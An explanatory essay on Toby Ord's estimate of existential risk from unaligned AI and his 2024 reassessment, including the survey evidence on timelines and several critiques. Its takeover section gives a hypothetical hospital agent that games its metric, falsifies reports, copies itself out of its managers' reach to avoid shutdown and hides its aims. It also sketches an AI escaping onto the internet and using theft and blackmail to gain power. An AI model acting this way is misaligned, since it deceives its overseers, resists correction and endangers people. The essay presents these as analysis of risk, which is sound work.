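# Toby Ord's One-in-Ten Estimate of Existential Risk from AI and His 2024 Reassessment

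## The Precipice, its risk table and the basic terms

An existential risk is a danger that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with no way back to a good future. People have tried to estimate the probability of such dangers since at least the 1990s. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, participants' median estimates were a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100 and a 5% chance that superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI) would cause it, according to a database of published estimates compiled by Aird (2020).

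In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from human values, would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. This was the largest single risk in the book, well above engineered pandemics and a hundred times the risk from nuclear war. He revisited the estimate four years later in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, after chatbots had changed both AI technology and the politics around it.

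Ord is an Australian who works at Oxford University, where he is now a Senior Researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. His early work dealt with the ethics of global health and poverty, and he says he turned to the far future slowly and with some reluctance. The Initiative's profile, *Dr Toby Ord*, credits him with founding Giving What We Can, a society whose 8,000 members have donated more than $300 million to charities they judge highly effective. He also helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. He is not an AI researcher by profession, but his first degree was in computer science, and he had advised the AI company DeepMind before the book came out. *Toby Ord*, a page on the website of the research institute Forethought, lists several of his articles from 2025 on the economics and governance of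 AI.

Ord's case in the book starts from an idea he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. Technology has multiplied what people can do, for good and ill, while their ability to make careful joint decisions about their future has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Since the first atomic bomb test in 1945, humanity has been gaining the means to ruin its entire future, and Ord calls the period that began then "the Precipice". He thinks it can last a few centuries at most, because either people reduce the risks and keep them low, or a catastrophe eventually happens.

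Before that period, all the risk came from nature, and Ord argues that this natural risk is small. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. The real figure must therefore be far below 1%, and Ord puts the total natural risk at roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Humanity has no such record of surviving nuclear weapons, laboratory-made viruses or AI, because nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century and the most dangerous forms of the other two for hardly any time.

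### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), he explained that this potential is the whole range of futures still open to humanity, and that its worth is the worth of the best futures people could realistically reach. Extinction would close off that range completely. An unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation would close off nearly all of it, as would a permanent dystopia, such as one maintained by a political or economic system that no one could change.

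Ord's definition of existential catastrophe sets a high bar. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and perhaps one in ten worldwide, but it does not meet the definition because civilisation carried on and humanity kept its potential. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* likewise notes that events loosely called "the end of the world" do not necessarily qualify, since a collapse has to be global before it can. Ord uses "humanity" broadly. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he did not mean it to exclude other animals or whatever might come after *Homo sapiens*. He would even accept digital successors, provided they could realise the potential that people have now. Successors whose existence had little value would not count.

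The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe matters a good deal for AI, though it seldom matters much for asteroids. In an interview published the week the book came out in Britain, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), Ord said he was not claiming that AI was an extinction risk. An AI system that had gone badly wrong might well keep people alive, if only because they would be among the most interesting things within its reach. But the system's goals would then determine the future, including the terms on which humans lived, and Ord counts that as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

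He also dates a catastrophe by the point of no return, which may come long before the visible harm. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when deflecting it or storing food could still have worked. For AI, it would be the moment when people lost control for good. His hundred-year estimates therefore count a permanent loss of control within the century, even though the consequences could come later.

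In this literature, "existential risk" can mean either a threat, as in "engineered pandemics are an existential risk", or the probability that such a threat ends in catastrophe over some stated period, as in "an existential risk of 1 in 30".

### The risk table

Ord gives his estimates in a single table. Each is the chance of an existential catastrophe from a particular source within the next 100 years. Aird's database gives this period as "by 2120".

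| Source of risk | Chance within the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks (such as nanotechnology) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
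| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to about 19%. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 18%, close to the rounded 1 in 6 in the bottom row. AI makes up more than half of the sum, so the total depends heavily on it. With AI at 1 in 100 and everything else unchanged, the total would fall to about 1 in 10. The estimates are also higher for dangers with less precedent. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, pointed this out to Ord, and he agreed that there was a strong connection. Only a long history can show that a danger's rate is low. He added that a little new evidence could change the large estimates for uncertain risks the most.

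These are personal probabilities, not measured frequencies. A personal probability is how strongly someone expects an event, given everything they know. A frequency comes from counting. For example, astronomers know roughly how many large asteroids pass near the Earth, and from that they can work out that the chance of one more than 10 kilometres across hitting in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. There are no past AI takeovers to count, so 1 in 10 can only be a personal probability.

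Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had used the table to separate his own subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that he did not expect the book's few pages on each danger to compel readers to accept his number. He gave numbers anyway because words like "serious" or "severe" can describe a one-in-a-million risk as easily as a one-in-ten risk. He meant the estimates to convey the right order of magnitude, and he wrote in the table's caption that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

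The table's estimates also assume that people will respond to the risks, above all to AI and engineered pandemics, as the technologies mature and near misses make the danger hard to ignore. Without that response, Ord would have put the total at about 1 in 3. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the revolver, one of which humanity will probably take out before pulling the trigger. He gave no separate business-as-usual figure for AI in that conversation, but the same reasoning applies, so the 1 in 10 already includes the safety work and regulation he thought likely when he wrote. New laws or research lower the number only to the extent that they go beyond what he had expected.

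Aird pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that Ord never says precisely what the table's "unaligned AI" row includes. Most of Ord's discussion concerns a system that seizes control of the future against human wishes, but he also mentions people gradually handing over power to AI systems and people deliberately misusing very powerful ones. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covers all of these. If it doesn't, the total risk from AI would be higher than the row suggests. Ord's own breakdown of the number (a 50% chance of AI that surpasses humanity, then a 20% chance of losing control of the future) suggests that it mainly covers loss of control, whether sudden or gradual. Misuse fits that breakdown poorly, because a dictator who misuses an obedient AI is still in control.

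### The technical terms

Ord's argument of 2020 and his second look in 2024 concern rather different machines, and a few terms are needed to describe them.

In 2020, Ord used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that outperforms humans at almost every task. Such a system could, for example, design a bridge, argue a lawsuit and run a chemistry laboratory better than the people who now do those jobs. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else would not qualify.

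An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to achieve a goal. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy video game StarCraft II, gathers resources, builds an army and responds to its opponent's moves in order to win. A program that translates an English sentence into French and then stops is not an agent, though a developer could use it to build one.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding actions that lead to success. Ord's main illustration, in a book extract published in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), is DeepMind's 2017 system AlphaZero. It started with the rules of chess and no human games to study, played against itself, and received a reward for winning. In less time than a professional takes to play two games, it was playing better than any human or traditional chess program. The same algorithm learned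 Go and within eight hours had far surpassed the best human players. A system's reward function is the rule that determines what earns a reward. For a board game, this rule fits on one line, but much of Ord's worry in 2020 was that nobody knew how to write one for human values.

Developers first train a language model to predict how a human-written passage continues, and they usually train it further afterwards, for instance to follow instructions. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such a model. AlphaZero, by contrast, was trained from the start to win games.

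Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system, and researchers often count it in arithmetic operations. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes the report for the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

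Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power. A developer can use it to train a larger version of the same model on more text, or to run the finished model for longer, for example on a hard mathematics problem before it answers. The balance between the two has been shifting. According to a passage of the same international report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), a growing part of recent progress comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, some of which let the model use more computing power.

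### The dates of the two texts

*The Precipice* went on sale in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, but Ord had finalised the text before Covid-19 appeared in late 2019. In the talk, he spoke of "about five years of changes" since he wrote it, which puts the writing at around the beginning of 2019. Ord therefore made the 1 in 10 estimate when game-playing agents such as AlphaZero were the leading work on AGI, more than three years before ChatGPT.

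He gave the talk on 4 February 2024 at EA Global: Bay Area, an effective altruism conference, and posted the transcript on 12 July, so its evidence dates from February or earlier. On AI, he concluded that much had changed since the book, but with "no clear direction for the overall risk".

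## How one in ten follows from two probabilities

When Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord in March 2020 why he rated the risk from AI so high, he split it into two questions. How likely are people to create something more intelligent than humanity in the next 100 years? And if they do, how likely is humanity to lose its whole potential? His answer to the first was about 50%. On the second, he gave humanity "only an 80% chance" of getting through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of failure. If A is the creation of AI that surpasses humanity and C is an existential catastrophe, then:

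P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The second factor is the conditional risk, a 1 in 5 probability of existential catastrophe if someone builds AGI. It is twice the 1 in 10 in Ord's table because the table also allows for a 50% chance that nobody builds AGI in that time. Anyone who quotes 1 in 10 as Ord's estimate of the risk if AGI is built is therefore giving half his actual figure.

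The formula omits the risk that AI short of human ability could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. A complete sum would add a second product, P(not A) × P(C given not A). Ord's 10% includes only the first product, so he either thought the second was negligible or never meant to count it.

Ord described the 10% as the chance that people lose control of the future "in a negative way", so the arrival of such AI would not be a catastrophe in itself. He allowed that people might succeed either by keeping control or by making sure that the AI systems build a future that is excellent by human standards. A handover that went well would therefore fall within the 80%.

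### Where the 50% comes from

In *The Precipice*, Ord says his approach is "very roughly" to start from the overall view of the expert community. He describes this as "something like a one in two chance" that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that surveys of the public also gave about 50%, and that the number fitted what he knew of the field. He thought anyone with a wildly different number had the burden of proof.

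The expert evidence he cites in the Nautilus extract is a 2016 survey, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which they called high-level machine intelligence. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061.

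The date 2061 therefore comes from the average curve, and individual forecasts differed widely. On average, respondents who took their first degrees in Asia put the 50% point 30 years away, while those who took them in North America put it 74 years away.

Ord's 50% is also clearly well below what this result implies for his hundred years, which run to about 2120. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a 50% chance by 2061 would become about 80% by 2120. That figure is only a rough guide, since an average of many people's curves tends to have a long tail.

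One in two over a century is much closer to the answer the same team got from a different question. It asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their average reached 50% only after 122 years, in 2138, or about 45% by 2120 on the same rough assumption. The two questions should have similar answers, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The respondents were also inconsistent about their own jobs. In each of the three main regions, the typical estimate for automating the work of an AI researcher was at least 80 years, although a machine that could do every task after 45 years could do that work too. One in two is a defensible reading of these answers, but so is anything from about 45% to 80%.

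The same survey has since been repeated with nearly identical questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results.

| Survey year | Respondents | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for every task hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey in late 2019, as Ord was finishing the book, gave 2060. Researchers who had also taken part in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. So the number Ord used was stable when he wrote. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and its competitors appeared, the date moved 13 years earlier.

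The jump looks real. The 2023 team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but found no sign that this had much effect on opinion. The team also asked for the dates in two ways. Half the respondents received fixed years and gave probabilities, while the other half received fixed probabilities and gave years. This change of wording made a large difference, with the first group reaching 50% after 34 years and the second after 17. Yet even 34 years was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37. The gap between tasks and occupations also remained, at about 70 years, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. They suggest that some people may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, or that going through jobs one by one made respondents more cautious.

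Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, ran a fourth round in 2024. Its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when she defended the survey's methods in the *FAQ* published by her research group, AI Impacts. Her strongest points concern who responds. In 2023 the team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, paid them for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that it would not especially attract people worried about AI. About 15% replied. She claims less for the forecasts themselves, which she regards as rough estimates.

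That seems right, partly for reasons unrelated to who replied. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts have to make several judgements when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers also have no track record of forecasting AGI. They predicted at least one nearer milestone too late. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them by the end of 2022.

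More recent forecasts put the first factor well above 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the institute's panel will agree that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. The target was easier than Ord's because it left out physical work and allowed the AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour, but the period was about 20 years shorter. With Ord's conditional risk unchanged, 80% would raise his estimate from 10% to 16%.

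Some groups give higher estimates. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 90% of the people who entered one 2025 forecasting survey expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. But most of them held views common in the AI safety community, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

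### How the result changes with each factor

The table below shows the product for other values of the two factors. Ord's own estimate is in the middle.

| Chance of AI surpassing humanity | Conditional risk 5% | Conditional risk 20% | Conditional risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | **10%** | 25% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18% | 45% |

Shorter timelines could at most double Ord's estimate, to 20%, because he already puts the chance that AGI will arrive at 50%. Certainty that catastrophe would follow AGI would multiply the estimate by five, to 50%. Most serious disagreement about Ord's number is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives.

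The table simplifies by treating the factors as independent. If AGI comes sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so the conditional risk probably goes up. Someone who moves from the middle row to the bottom row because of fast recent progress may therefore have to move to the right too. Ord's 20% is an average over early and late arrivals, and he gave no breakdown by date.

Ord also treated expert opinion differently in the two factors. For the first, he took the view of AI researchers in general, but for the second he relied on the few who were trying to align AI with human values and finding it very hard. The median respondent to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" in the long run. If Ord had deferred to the typical researcher on both questions, he would have reached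 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%.

Part of this gap comes from definitions, because Ord counts futures in which people survive without any control over their fate. But the 2023 survey included a question that named both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts reports that the median answers to its different versions were still only 5% or 10%. Another part comes from the choice of average. A median ignores how high the highest answers are, and between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. There is a good case for listening to specialists, but people who expect a problem to be hard and dangerous are more likely to choose to work on it.

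Ord did not think such differences mattered much. When Wiblin suggested that 95% confidence in a good outcome would be a strong claim about a technology that did not yet exist, Ord agreed but said it was not unreasonable. He said that his number was "just not all that different, really, from 2%". He argued that it would not take much evidence to move someone by a factor of five on a question this uncertain, and that people should act in much the same way at either level of risk. This is a fair defence of the estimate as a guide to priorities, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to let a company build AGI at all, where conditional risks of 4% and 20% might lead to different answers.

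### What the figure depends on

Neither factor is specific to one training method. In the Nautilus extract, Ord calls the combination of neural networks and reinforcement learning "one of the leading paradigms" for reaching AGI, and his account of how things might go wrong relies heavily on it, but the first factor covers AGI by any route. The 50% therefore includes the possibility that larger training runs stop producing better systems and researchers reach AGI through new ideas instead. A change in the technology, such as the rise of language models, alters the estimate only if it changes how likely AGI is or how dangerous it would be.

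Ord also assumed that the AI would be an agent. The book refers to AI agents, whereas the survey question was only about machines that could do every task. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be "a lot less worried" about a highly intelligent system that was not an agent, provided that nobody could or would turn it into one. The survey evidence for the first factor includes such systems, so his 20% has to allow for the chance that AGI is not an agent.

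Unlike Ord's estimate, the surveys were also conditional. In the 2023 version, respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". An unconditional estimate has to include the chance that a great war or a pandemic stops AI research first. This probably lowers the probability by a few percentage points, much less than the difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

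Ord included people's expected protective efforts in his estimates because a "business as usual" forecast requires a definition of what is usual. When Koehler asked whether he meant today's level of effort or none at all, Ord chose today's level but said the idea was hard to define. An ordinary probability avoids this problem because it is a best guess at what will happen, including how people respond.

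Ord's business-as-usual figure of 1 in 3 covers all the dangers together, but if they are independent, his table limits how much of that risk could come from AI. Doubling the risk in every row would bring the total very close to 1 in 3, with AI at 20%. If only the risks from AI and engineered pandemics rose, by the same proportion, AI would have to reach about 23%. If all the extra risk came from AI, it would have to reach about 27%. A plausible figure for AI without the extra effort is therefore between 1 in 5 and about 1 in 4. With the chance of AGI still at 50%, this implies a conditional risk of 40% to 54%, compared with the 20% he used. He was apparently counting on people's response to remove at least half of the danger.

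Ord had some doubts about that response. Koehler suggested that a clear danger might partly limit itself, since nobody would switch on a machine that everyone knew to be deadly. Ord replied that nuclear weapons had not worked like that, because the threat of mutual destruction had given governments a reason to build more of them. He also expected the arguments about AI to stay uncertain. If a rational person would see a 20% chance of disaster, some developers would still put it at 50% and others at 2%. Those who said 2% would go ahead, and they could then decide the outcome for everybody.

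Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, also estimated the risk at 1 in 10, but for a world in which longtermists, people who give priority to the far future, take no action on AI. Assuming that their work would halve the risk, he expected a real-world chance of about 1 in 20. If AGI arrives this century, there is less time to prepare, but this would raise his estimate only slightly. Ord's estimate under the same condition is 1 in 5, about four times Shah's.

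Shah thought this was a small difference given the uncertainty, and called the 1 in 20 "very made up". In a later comment, he considered adding about four percentage points to account for the possibility of a sudden leap in AI abilities. That would raise his estimate to roughly 9% and narrow the gap to about a factor of two.

Shah's condition also differs from Ord's business as usual. In Shah's scenario longtermists do nothing but plenty of other people still argue for caution, whereas in Ord's everyone, including longtermists, carries on at about the 2020 level. Shah also estimated only the risk from misaligned systems, while the scope of Ord's number is unclear.

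### Which failures count as unaligned AI

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird distinguishes five ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. An AI system might not try to do what its operators want, and might seize power for its own ends. It might try to do what they want but make a disastrous mistake. It might serve a malicious or power-hungry operator. It might serve values that humanity believes it holds but would reject on reflection. Or AI that is not an agent might make the world more dangerous as a side effect of normal use, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

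Aird saw three possible readings of Ord's 1 in 10. It might be the combined risk from all five. It might cover only some of them because Ord thought the others negligible. Or it might cover only some of them while the others pose a serious risk that Ord never estimated.

In the book, Ord calls an AI system seizing control "the most plausible existential risk from AI", but adds that experts disagree about whether it is a greater threat than a gradual handover of power or deliberate misuse.

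A gradual handover fits both of Ord's factors because it needs AI that can take over most human work and ends with people no longer in charge of their future. A disastrous mistake by a superhuman system could also fit if people never regained control. A system that faithfully served the wrong values could fit too, if it left people unable to change course. Destabilised nuclear strategy does not fit, since it could happen without AI that surpasses humanity.

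It is less clear where misuse fits in Ord's estimates. A dictator armed with AGI would still be in charge, but Ord's question in the interview was about the loss of "our whole potential", and a permanent dictatorship would count as that. According to Aird, the table's row for other human-caused risks includes dystopian scenarios, so Ord may have counted such a dictatorship there. That row is only 1 in 50, and it also covers nanotechnology, hostile aliens and microbes brought back from other planets.

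If misuse belongs in that row, then Ord must have considered it much less dangerous than loss of control. Aird tentatively disagreed. He suspected that each of the first four kinds of failure might add substantially to the risk, and that none added more than the other three combined. If he is right and Ord's 10% covers only AI systems that seize power for their own ends, the four together would pose a risk of at least 20%.

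## The 2020 argument that advanced agents could take control

Ord's 1 in 5 estimate rests on an argument that if people built something more intelligent than themselves and gave it the wrong goal, it could take control of the future and would probably have a reason to. The number itself comes from Ord's judgment of how likely people are to prevent this, not from the argument.

In the Nautilus extract, Ord begins by observing that people can choose their future, whereas chimpanzees and blackbirds have to live with whatever people choose. He attributes the difference to human mental abilities. He told Wiblin and colleagues that these include communication, learning and teamwork, both within and between generations, as well as individual cleverness. An AGI better than people at nearly all of this would take away the advantage that put them in charge. Ord did not think this settled the matter,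 since there are many ways people might hope to keep control of a more intelligent machine, but the researchers working on such methods were struggling.

### Why the goal would probably be wrong

The leading systems of 2019 learned by maximising reward. In 2015, for example, researchers designed an algorithm that used only the score and the pixels on the screen to learn dozens of Atari video games, and played them far better than people. Ord argues that, with enough intelligence and experience, such an agent becomes extremely good at steering its surroundings into whatever states earn a high reward, which is useful only if people want those states.

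Designers can either write the reward function themselves or have the agent learn it, for instance by watching what people do. Ord thought neither method could yet capture human values, which are too complex and subtle to write down and too hard to infer from behaviour. People also disagree with one another, change their minds and are often unsure what they value. He concluded that any near-term attempt would give the agent "only a flawed copy" of human values.

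The flaws might do little harm in a weak system, but a more capable system can change the world more, so the same flaws take the world further from what people wanted. Ord's examples from fiction are the shallow contentment of *Brave New World* and the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people so thoroughly that the people have nothing left to do. He considers even these something like best cases, because they assume that the builders were trying to serve human values. Some developers would care more about winning wars or making money.

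### Why a wrong goal leads to resistance

The next step concerns instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve something else. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and very hard to achieve after someone has switched the agent off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

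A simple example shows how this works. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to shorten waiting times in its emergency department. The agent earns one point for every day on which the recorded average wait is under an hour, and it has 100 days to run. The record starts when a patient registers, so the agent can also meet its target by making people queue to register. It has three plans:

- It organises the beds and staff as well as it can. It meets the target on 60 days and earns 60 points.
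- It delays registration and does nothing to hide this. It meets the target every day until the managers notice on the tenth day and switch it off, so it earns 10 points.
- It delays registration, falsifies the managers' reports and copies itself to a computer they cannot reach. If this has a 90% chance of working, and earns nothing when it fails, the expected reward is 0.9 × 100 = 90 points.

An agent that maximises expected reward will choose the third plan. It gets no points for survival itself, but it would lose 90 points if the managers switched it off on the tenth day. The managers could try to fix this by awarding 100 points for a shutdown, but then the agent would get the most reward by provoking them into switching it off.

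The choice also depends on the agent's ability. If the deception had only a 50% chance of working, it would be worth 50 points on average, and the agent would earn more by doing the job properly. A weak version could therefore behave well throughout testing, while a stronger version with the same goal deceived its owners. Ord says more generally that a system whose plans people would obstruct has a reason to hide them until it is too late for "meaningful resistance".

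The example assumes that the agent counts points from all 100 days. If it counted only today's points, a shutdown tomorrow would not lower its total. Ord accepted this condition when he told Wiblin and colleagues that he was concerned about "patient" maximising agents.

The argument predates Ord's book. Steve Omohundro described these shared instrumental goals in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Without that thesis, one might hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was good and pursue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had been making a similar case since the 2000s. In 2024, Ord called the argument "the classical threat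 scenario of Yudkowsky & Bostrom" and said it was the one he had focused on in the book. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that famous computer scientists had made such arguments in the last century.

### Gaining power without robots

Ord blames Hollywood for the idea that an AI system would need robots to take over. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of large parts of the world by using words to get other people to fight for them. A system that can produce text, pictures and sound could do the same if it could persuade, pay or threaten enough people.

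Ord describes one possible route to control, as a lower bound on what a highly intelligent system could do. The system gets access to the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers. It takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and uses the money, along with blackmail and propaganda, to recruit people. By then, it would be as powerful as a large criminal organisation and much harder to destroy. It might then improve its own intelligence, invent weapons, manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have its human recruits use weapons of mass destruction against everyone else.

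The first half of this route is much better supported than the second. Ord points out that criminals have already hacked computers, emptied bank accounts and blackmailed people over the internet. But no criminal group has gone on to control the world, and for the second half he relies on the system being far more intelligent than any human gang. His best evidence that such a rise to power is possible is that humanity grew from fewer than a million individuals to a species with decisive control over the future.

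### Which steps depend on reinforcement learning

Ord told the whole story about reinforcement-learning agents, but only parts of it need them.

| Step | Does it need reinforcement learning? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Superior intelligence can bring control | No | Better abilities than people have, and opportunities to use them |
| Nobody can put human values into the reward function | Yes, as Ord states it | A training method that relies on a reward function |
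| A wrong goal gives the system reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources | No | Long-term goals and the ability to plan |
| The system resists changes to its reward function | Only in this wording | Any goal that a change would make harder to achieve |
| The system hides its aims | No | An understanding of how people would react |
| The system gains power through the internet | No | Internet access, and skill at hacking or persuasion |

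Reinforcement learning gave Ord reasons to expect that advanced AI would pursue goals and that those goals would be wrong. Without it, the middle of the argument still holds for any capable system with long-term goals, but the argument needs another explanation of why people would build such a system and why its goals would be bad.

Later versions of the argument leave reward out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states it for intelligent agents in general and compares building agents much more intelligent than humans to "playing with fire". *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI's instrumental goals to refuelling. Nearly all drivers have to stop for fuel, wherever they are going.

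The distinction explains much of Ord's change of view in 2024. He said then that language models are "not (inherently) agents", so the classical scenario does not directly apply to them. In 2020 he had told Wiblin and colleagues that many of the problems remain even in a system that only answers questions, if it picks whichever answer it expects people to rate most highly. Such a system is an agent with a single kind of action, and it has a reason to give answers that please people whether or not they are true. He would prefer a system that chooses answers because they are true, without regard to the consequences of giving them.

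Ord's description of reinforcement learning also has a weakness, because he writes as though the finished agent wants reward. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in a 2020 discussion that developers give the specification to the training process, and the trained system may end up with some other goal that happened to earn reward during training. Even a perfect reward function would then not guarantee a safe agent, which makes Ord's argument less tidy but no less worrying.

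### From the argument to 1 in 5

None of these steps has a probability attached. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if people create something more intelligent than themselves, an estimate of the chance that they will lose control should start "somewhere between 5% and 95%". He saw no reason to start near zero and demand proof. Because of the difficulties alignment researchers reported, he would not go below 20%, which is already towards the low end of his starting range.

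Ord also cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which 70% agreed with computer scientist Stuart Russell's broad argument for why advanced AI with misaligned values might be dangerous. This is good evidence that the concern was respectable, but someone can accept Russell's argument and still think the danger is small.

The importance of the starting point depends on whether there is a special reason for doubt. Ord said a sceptical stance makes sense only to correct a problem such as bias or frequent false alarms. James Fodor, a critic of the book, thinks there is such a problem, because people have wrongly predicted the end of the world for a very long time.

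### Fodor's objections

Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, divides the risk into four steps. He gives a 50% chance that someone develops AGI within a century, then 10% that it gains the power to dominate humanity, 10% that it has a reason to, and 10% that it causes extinction or keeps control permanently:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor's estimate is 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's, though Fodor warns against taking his numbers very seriously. Both put the chance of AGI at 50%, so they differ only on the risk if AGI is developed, which Fodor puts at 0.1% and Ord at 20%.

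Fodor did criticise Ord's optimism about the technology. Ord had called the Atari systems "a proof of concept for artificial general agents", and Fodor replied that these games have few possible moves and a clear score, unlike the real world. He was right about the games, and Ord himself later called the game-playing systems of that period "quite narrow" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, noting that AlphaZero could play chess, shogi and Go but no games with chance or hidden information. Fodor also doubted that deep learning could generalise without substantially new ideas, but this doubt has held up poorly. In the same interview, Ord described the rise of large language models as a "spectacular improvement in generality".

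Fodor's second objection is that power does not come from intelligence. He argues that Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their generation, and that they rose by taking over existing governments and parties. An AI with no body would struggle to inspire loyalty or fear, and its human agents might turn on it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that it does not matter whether the ability is called intelligence. He saw a reasonable chance that future AI will be better than people at whatever mental skills let some people dominate others, and noted that people already build relationships through laptop screens. Fodor's examples arguably also support Ord, because if dictators could take over existing institutions, an AI system would not have to build its own.

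The third objection, about motive, is the strongest. Fodor argues that Ord assumes a system that maximises reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough, follow habits or avoid risks. In the hospital example, an agent that wanted only 50 points would do the job honestly, because this is certain to earn enough and the deception might fail, but an agent that wanted 80 would still choose the deception. So an agent that does not maximise is safer only when its target is low enough to reach by acceptable means. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, likewise presents the case for dangerous power-seeking as holding "under certain assumptions".

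Shah agreed with Fodor that this part of Ord's argument was weak, and preferred a version from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that AI researchers have always aimed to build machines that are as good as possible at achieving fixed objectives. He concludes that researchers have to change this aim, because fully succeeding with even slightly wrong objectives would be disastrous. Ngo was unconvinced, because nobody is close to building a perfect optimiser. He compared the argument to opposing larger bombs because a large enough bomb would collapse into a black hole. Shah answered that if he knew this about bombs but didn't know how large was large enough, he would want people to stop making them bigger.

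Fodor suggested that the first AGI might be a human brain emulated on a computer, and that people could then teach it values much as they teach children. This was a reasonable suggestion in 2020, but AI has since advanced by other means.

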